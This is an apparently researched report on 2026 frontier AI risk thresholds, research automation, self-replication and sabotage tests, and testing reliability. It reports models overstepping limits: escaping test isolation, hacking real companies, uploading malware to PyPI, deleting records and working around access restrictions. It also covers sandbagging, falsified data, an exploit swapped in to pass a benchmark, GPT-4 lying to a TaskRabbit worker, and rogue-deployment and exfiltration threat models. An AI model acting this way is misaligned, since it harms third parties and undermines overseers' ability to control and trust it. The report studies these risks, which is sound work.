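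The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength in bits. Each bit lost halves the work an attacker must do, so the attack reduces that work by far more than half. No one had put HAWK into use, and its designers withdrew it the next day. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, with guidance from human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated form of a widely used encryption method.

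More serious findings followed on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have moved up their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

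Secrecy makes it hard to judge how serious the weaknesses are. However, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cyber agency, which got its information from the US government, considers the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. A real weakness can still require too much computing power for anyone to exploit today.

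OpenAI's Critical threshold fits these discoveries poorly. Its first condition is about exploits for flaws in particular systems, whereas a weakness in an algorithm can affect every system that uses it. Such a weakness is also harder to fix than a browser flaw, which maintainers can patch with an update, because replacing an algorithm means changing many programs and devices, some of which are hard to update. The first condition also requires a model to work without human intervention. People guided the HAWK and RSA work, so those results don't show that a model can do it alone. But a model that doesn't meet this condition could still help people find a weakness with wider consequences than any single exploit.

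## Automation of AI research

The programming skill and persistence that help a model break into a network also help it do AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the first time it had released a model with that rating. Faster research means models reach every other threshold sooner, so a company that expected two years to prepare for models that can design new biological weapons might have only one.

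Faster progress also leaves less time to test each model, and the tests may become less trustworthy. Anthropic warns that models able to automate AI research might also produce much of the analysis that developers use to judge risk. A model that is good at deception could then tamper with the evidence about itself.

Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI models build their more capable successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope it will lead to a breakthrough in alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions and values. Many safety experts fear that other abilities would improve much faster than alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company is working toward recursive self-improvement but does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

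### What the thresholds require

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model can reach this level even if people still choose the questions and judge the results.

The Critical level in OpenAI's framework requires fully automated research, and the framework names two signs of it. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would take about four weeks.

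Anthropic's threshold is part of a wider category that covers research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to measure.

The first is substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. The models only have to be capable of the work, so Anthropic could cross this threshold without dismissing anyone. But one serious weakness, such as poor judgment about which experiments to run, would keep them below it.

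The second is acceleration. Anthropic would have to see AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, or expect them to. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without much AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

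Anthropic recommends much stronger protections past this point. It says developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with full access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

### Why doubling progress is so demanding

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these gains amount to a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. The gains multiply from year to year, so two ordinary years produce a scale-up of 81 times (9 × 9). At double the rate of progress, developers would achieve that in one year. Doubling the annual scale-up to 18 times would make progress only about 32 per cent faster than normal.

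Suppose AI speeds up research on algorithms but not the construction of chips and data centers, so that computing power still triples each year. An 81-fold overall gain in one year would then require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal gains (3 × 3 × 3). Automation would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall.

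Tripling algorithmic progress could take far more than three times as much research. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Extra researchers may repeat one another's work, the easiest improvements tend to come first, and everyone shares a limited supply of chips. For example, if algorithmic progress grew with the square root of research output, tripling progress would require nine times the output.

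Some steps also take just as long however fast the others become. A ten-day experiment might involve six days of programming and four days of waiting for results and deciding what they mean. If agents cut the programming to one day, the experiment takes five days, which is twice as fast. If they eliminate the programming time, it still takes four days, which is 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also expects that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

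In the week after OpenAI introduced new security rules restricting Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. Holding back one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

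### METR's time horizon

Developers need warning of automation before it changes the pace of progress. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work models can do on their own. It works like the AI Security Institute's figure for cyber tasks, but METR usually reports it at a 50 per cent success rate.

METR starts with a collection of software and research tasks, some of which take a person a few seconds and others many hours. It has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed, or estimates the time where it has no such record. A model then attempts each task several times. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

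P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* controls how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *k* that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

A model with a time horizon of ten hours might succeed on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. On this curve, it would succeed on 20 per cent of 50-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80 per cent reliability would be a fifth of the headline figure, about the ratio METR found in its first study. The hours measure how long the task would take a person, and the model may run for much less time.

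That first study, published in March 2025, covered models going back to GPT-2, whose horizon in 2019 was about two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Since 2024 it has doubled roughly every four months, or grown about eightfold a year.

The estimates have become much less precise as models have improved. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, which is four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR had too few very long tasks to find the task length at which the model would fail half the time, and stronger models have made this problem worse. Cheating by models on the tasks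 can also distort the estimates.

A long time horizon doesn't prove that a model can do research. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, while a researcher often has to decide what to attempt and whether a puzzling result matters. The people whose times served as the human baseline were also usually new to the code they worked on, so a "ten-hour" task in the test may take much less time for a company employee who already knows the code. The trend is strong evidence that models can carry out increasingly long technical tasks, but it doesn't show when they will replace researchers.

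### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI tests skills closer to its own research. It introduced a set of five tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and used them again for Astra in September 2026. Models had nearly saturated one of the older tests, and another turned out to include problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
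| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve small open models at tasks such as mathematics and programming in five hours | 0 for no improvement, 1 for matching a reference version tuned to follow instructions |
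| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems taken from public competitions | Rank among a set of strong solutions |

OpenAI considers debugging a possible early sign of wider research ability. Bugs waste computing power and delay results, and fixing them often means searching through a lot of information without building anything new. The bugs in this test had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. The test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training environments without knowing what to look for.

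Astra scored 78.05 per cent on the debugging test, meaningfully better than Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. That score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, if OpenAI counted each one once. Each bug would then be worth about 2.4 percentage points, and with so few bugs, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 63 to 88 per cent. A small shortfall on this test would therefore be weak evidence that a model was below High.

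Astra also did better than Sol at NanoGPT. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Small gains like these can matter in large systems. However, OpenAI points out that success on one chip doesn't show that a model can plan and run the training of a frontier model, where a mistake can waste far more computing power.

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the rating below High, because an intern who occasionally completes a project of several days may still be much less useful than a dependable mid-career engineer. But OpenAI had not published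 a measurement that precisely distinguishes the two.

### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, less than eleven weeks after Astra's release. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first such model that it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

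The word "meets" indicates little about the strength of the evidence, since OpenAI also used it in the same passage for the model's High rating in biology, a level it had assigned to the first Astra as a precaution. Mowshowitz had expected the self-improvement rating and praised OpenAI for admitting it rather than avoiding the question. He was less impressed by the extra monitoring and alignment checks, which he did not expect to be enough in the situations where they mattered most.

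The rating probably cost OpenAI little, because the model's Critical rating for cyberattack already required strong security and monitoring inside the company.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

The day after the release, OpenAI published a second report on its own research, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It groups the company's measures into inputs (such as spending on agents), the research process, and outputs (such as code and experiments). These measures give a better idea than test scores of what an assistant at this level does day to day.

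Inputs have risen fastest. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November the top researchers' agents were costing up to $23,000 a day.

Total agent running time passed total human working time in the research organization around June. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, about the same as one agent per researcher running around the clock. This total includes time agents spent on failed approaches, so it does not mean that they did three times as much useful work as people.

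The mix of work done by OpenAI's agents has also changed. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents did.

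Agents also complete more of their assignments alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are much lower than METR's time horizons might suggest. On these figures, agents at OpenAI completed half their tasks alone only when the tasks would take a person a few hours or less. METR had estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for a model released eight months earlier.

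The two measures count different things. OpenAI does not count a task as unaided if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded and the hint only saved time. In its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Real assignments are also less tidy than test tasks. Researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve, in which case the rise in success rates would understate the progress.

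OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A mid-career engineer would be expected to complete more than a quarter of such programming tasks without help. However, the High definition concerns the assistant's total effect, and several fast agents working at once may help a researcher as much as one good engineer, even if each agent often fails.

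Output figures are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown significantly since it began counting in January 2025, and that alone would allow more experiments. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it can't say by how much because it has no comparable group of researchers working without them.

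### Measured effects on productivity

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a controlled trial to measure how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

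The models in that trial are now very old, and developers who know a project thoroughly have less to gain from help. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is making them faster or slower. A company that asks its researchers how much AI helps them may therefore get a confident but very inaccurate answer.

In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second trial. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

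METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to work without it, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. The trial therefore missed some of the cases in which AI was likely to help most. Any company that ran such an experiment on its own researchers in late 2026, when agents do far more of the work, would face the same problem.

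Neither trial measured AI research itself. Even a reliable estimate of programming speed would not translate directly into a rate of research progress, which is also limited by computing power, judgment and diminishing returns.

### Why two companies can rate similar models differently

AI now writes most of the code at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company's threshold for automated research is based on the share of code a model writes. In April 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview below its threshold. Seven months later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold. Both judgments can be right even if the models are equally capable, because the two thresholds are different.

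| Threshold | What has to happen | Role left for human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Directing the work |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate | Not specified |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace the whole research staff | None necessary |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated research, or generational improvements in a fifth of the 2024 time | None necessary, if research is fully automated |

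In an example from Anthropic, agents double the pace of algorithmic progress at a company, so that algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. If computing power still triples, the effective scale-up is 27 times, and overall progress is 50 per cent faster than normal. An assistant with that effect would very likely reach OpenAI's High threshold. It would fall well short of the doubling of overall progress in Anthropic's threshold, and it would also fail Anthropic's substitution test if people still had to choose the experiments.

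OpenAI and Anthropic also look for different evidence. OpenAI can give a new model a fixed set of tests before release. For the acceleration test, Anthropic has to judge the pace of progress across several generations of models and work out what caused it. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that AI help doesn't count if it only keeps progress steady.

Anthropic has reason to reserve its strongest protections for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which would be much more serious than the arrival of a very good assistant. But the company could recognize the doubling late, when it has less time to respond. OpenAI's High level gives an earlier warning. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

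## Acting outside human control

In a loss of control, no person directs the harm, unlike when someone misuses a model for weapons or cyberattacks. As models do more of the research at AI companies, they get more chances to interfere with it.

To cause a catastrophe on its own, a model would have to work for long periods without help, get money and computing power, and avoid notice until it was too late to stop it. To keep running if its developer tried to shut it down, it would probably need copies of itself on computers the developer didn't control. It would also need a tendency to act this way.

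In 2023, testers examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself. By 2026, the main question was whether a model could sabotage the organization using it. A model working inside a company has less to acquire on its own, because the company already gives it computing power, passwords and important tasks.

### Tests of self-replication

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023) lists some of the tasks, including setting up a language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity. In the best-known trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. The testers still found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating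 on its own. They could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, so they may have missed some of its abilities.

The AI Security Institute later built a more systematic test called RepliBench. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of storage, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. In the first published results, from April 2025, models could rent cloud computers and copy out weakly protected parameters, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute found a similar pattern in the third quarter of 2025, when the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

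Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its self-replication tasks as simplified, and each covers only part of the process, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that a model could copy itself in 60 per cent of attempts. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of RepliBench's four areas, and the chances were independent, it would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent for each area, it would pass all four about 66 per cent of the time. The ability to complete the whole process could therefore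 appear quite suddenly, after years of steadily rising scores on the separate tasks.

The institute does not appear to have published newer scores, so its trend stops before the 2026 models, which are much better at breaking into computers.

### Sabotage from the inside

Anthropic's threshold for this danger depends on whether a model has enough access, trust and skill to make catastrophic sabotage plausible, and a model can meet it without any sign of harmful intent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably complete complex technical work and people review everything they do. The report considers it "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as a senior employee might.

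A company can therefore move toward the threshold by changing how it works, even if its model stays the same. Anthropic has moved in that direction, since a Claude model now also reviews proposed changes to the company's code. Mowshowitz infers in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews.

Anthropic lists eight ways a model could misuse its position. It might do deliberately poor work across safety research, or undermine one particular project. It might hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train that model. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep an unauthorized copy running inside it. It might also interfere with research at other AI developers, or with decisions in major governments. Self-replication, which was central to the GPT-4 tests, is directly relevant to only one or two of the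 eight.

Anthropic gives priority to the risk of sabotage that would greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50 per cent or more. A model could do this without causing any visible damage itself. For example, it could alter the results of safety research, and people might then trust a later, more capable model that they should have kept under tight restrictions.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to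 make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find and stop it. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The companies could leave the exercise silently and remove private details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to its assessment. These conditions probably made the published picture more favorable to the companies, so METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more persuasive. The finding is a judgment about what agents could have done, not a report that any had done it.

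### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day and then entered Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reports that the disclosure led the company to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and that it found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed.

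| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
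| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

All four incidents happened in exercises, built by one outside company, where a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

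Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access deliberately rather than by mistake.

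### Ability, tendency and faulty tests

The incidents are strong evidence of ability. OpenAI's models defeated the isolation around them, and the Claude models worked for many hours without human guidance. Mythos 5 also showed some of the resourcefulness that self-replication would require. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. This is a small version of the identity problem that had held models back on RepliBench, though getting past one website's sign-up page is much easier than securing computing power for months. Anthropic does not report that any of the models copied itself.

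The tendency to act outside human control is harder to judge, because the prompts instructed Claude to attack a computer and stated that it could not reach anything outside the exercise. In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude appeared to believe the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

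Anthropic tested the explanation by restarting the models from points within the transcripts and changing the evidence it gave them. When it made the real internet easier to recognize, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm but did not meaningfully change its behavior. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown individual results from the incident without the earlier context.

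Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The company also found recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release tests had not shown how severe they were.

The models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was not authorized to, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. The internal research model stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so the fact that it stopped is not very reassuring.

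Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem less reckless, and Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their 30 per cent rate is too high to ignore, but it doesn't mean they would attack a real system that often.

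Faulty test environments made most of these incidents possible. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, and that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it has studied in depth. This is a good reason to expect fewer break-ins of this kind from ordinary use, but a weaker reason to trust the models. The lack of isolation did not force them to attack third parties, and OpenAI's models got out by breaking through a barrier.

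Milder cases have also appeared outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. They suggest that a tendency to work around restrictions also exists in models that have not been told to hack something.

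### Why Anthropic raised the risk to "low"

Anthropic had already begun to qualify its rating before changing it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 as very low but "not fully negligible". The February 2026 report used almost the same wording for Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card at first described the risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating to low.

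Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

The report divides misalignment into three kinds. One is the misalignment Anthropic already knows about. Another is unknown but pervasive, meaning that it would affect a model's behavior in many situations. The last is unknown and context-dependent, so it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic estimates the total risk by adding up, for the three kinds:

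risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic argues that at least one of these factors is small in each case. For example, it thinks severe pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up already, and that safeguards would probably stop most catastrophic harm from the other two kinds.

This method can underestimate risk because its factors can rise together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a severe hidden flaw, and safeguards would miss a tenth of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 1,000. If the model were good at acting covertly, the chance of a hidden flaw might be 1 in 10 and safeguards might miss half the harm, which gives 1 in 20. Wrongly assuming that the model lacked this ability would therefore make the estimate 50 times too low. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims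 would fail if models had strong covert abilities, which it considers unlikely.

Anthropic based the new rating on the cybersecurity incidents, not on this calculation. It said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that senior people at the company had argued on both sides. This detail came from a review of the draft by Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents and messages. The review described the section as candid but part of it as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published the report without addressing it in more detail. Mythos 5 had itself uploaded malicious software to PyPI, so its review is an odd safeguard, although it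 did produce criticisms that outsiders could not have made.

Mowshowitz thinks "very low" would have been misleading and is inclined to call the risk medium. Anthropic assigns a low risk to deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly corrupting a model's training, and Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. The report also relies on Anthropic noticing when models misbehave, yet the company didn't notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

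The fourth incident strengthens this objection. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026, a month before Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August. The harm was far from catastrophic, so the February rating could still have been right, but Anthropic made it without some of the most relevant evidence.

Raising the rating was therefore justified, but its significance is less clear because Mowshowitz sees no strict definition separating "low" from "very low". Outside reviewers have had limited means to check the rating. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR has much wider access for its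 separate investigation of the four incidents, including to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

### Recklessness or early loss of control

Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not evidence of a new kind of misalignment. Each model kept to its assigned exercise, and some tried to stop. The company found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. On this reading, the models went too far in trying to complete a task, and better training, clearer instructions and properly isolated tests should make such behavior much rarer.

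Two findings make Mythos 5's own explanation less trustworthy, though neither shows that it had a hidden plan. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its internal activity also gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned overall than its predecessor but harder to monitor.

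A model can act outside human control without having a hidden plan. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's August analysis focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, while much of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental. Anthropic's February report had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of catastrophe. A reckless agent with access to a company's training systems could corrupt a future model while trying to finish an ordinary assignment.

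Recklessness is the better explanation of what the Claude models did, because it accounts for both the attacks and the lack of concealment. It is also a form of lost control, at least for the hours in which a model attacked real organizations and nobody intervened. The incidents do not show a model that people could not stop once they noticed what it was doing. Evidence of such a model would include an agent that kept running after its task ended, hid its actions from its developer, or resisted shutdown.

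## What makes the tests unreliable

A model that hid its actions from its developer could also behave well during tests. Most testing errors have more ordinary causes, such as too little time to test or test answers appearing in the model's training data. Some errors make a model look weaker or safer than it is, and others make it look more capable or dangerous, so developers can't correct for them all by adding a safety margin.

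### Weak elicitation and short deadlines

Testers usually get less out of a model than determined users eventually will, which makes dangerous abilities look weaker than they are. Scores can depend heavily on how much the tester lets the model reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a test in which the model plays unfamiliar games, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort, 38.6 per cent at medium and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. Choosing low effort would not have saved money, because that setting cost $38,166 overall, compared with $26,098 for the maximum. Extra effort matters little once a model is near the top of the scale. In ARC Prize's other set of results, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

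Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five. In Irregular's long cyber scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts but completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The second figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do if nobody notices the failed attempts.

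The same testing company can get different results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10 per cent, in Irregular's test of real software and hardware. When Irregular compared Sol with Astra in September, Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15 per cent. OpenAI does not explain the change. Irregular may have improved its elicitation, or the later set of challenges may have been easier.

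Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers often have little of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how, for one estimate, METR tries different tools on a small set of tasks, runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, and has people review suspicious runs. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but with breakdowns and reviews the work takes at least one or two weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days.

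A short test is especially likely to miss rare behavior. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester with time for only 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When Astra was instructed to underperform covertly, OpenAI could not reliably detect it. This weakens conclusions that rest on low scores, including OpenAI's judgment that Astra is below the Critical level in biology, though it does not show that Astra underperforms without such an instruction.

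Sandbagging could easily be mistaken for ordinary noise. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the High biology tests had dropped slightly. Sandbagging, refusals or chance could each explain such a small drop, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Contaminated tests and leaked hints

OpenAI can treat its scores as lower bounds only if they reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure. When a test is contaminated, the answers were available to the model beforehand, usually in its training data, and its score is too high.

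ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 published flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and Sol scored 78.5 per cent. In one task, Astra received a description of a flaw from 2023 and the code that fixed it, but failed to produce a working attack. It then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code on the target. ExploitBench gives full credit for running code on the target by any method.

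A model that can recall published software flaws is useful for attacking people who haven't updated their software. But that recall is poor evidence that the model can exploit a flaw nobody has written about, which OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

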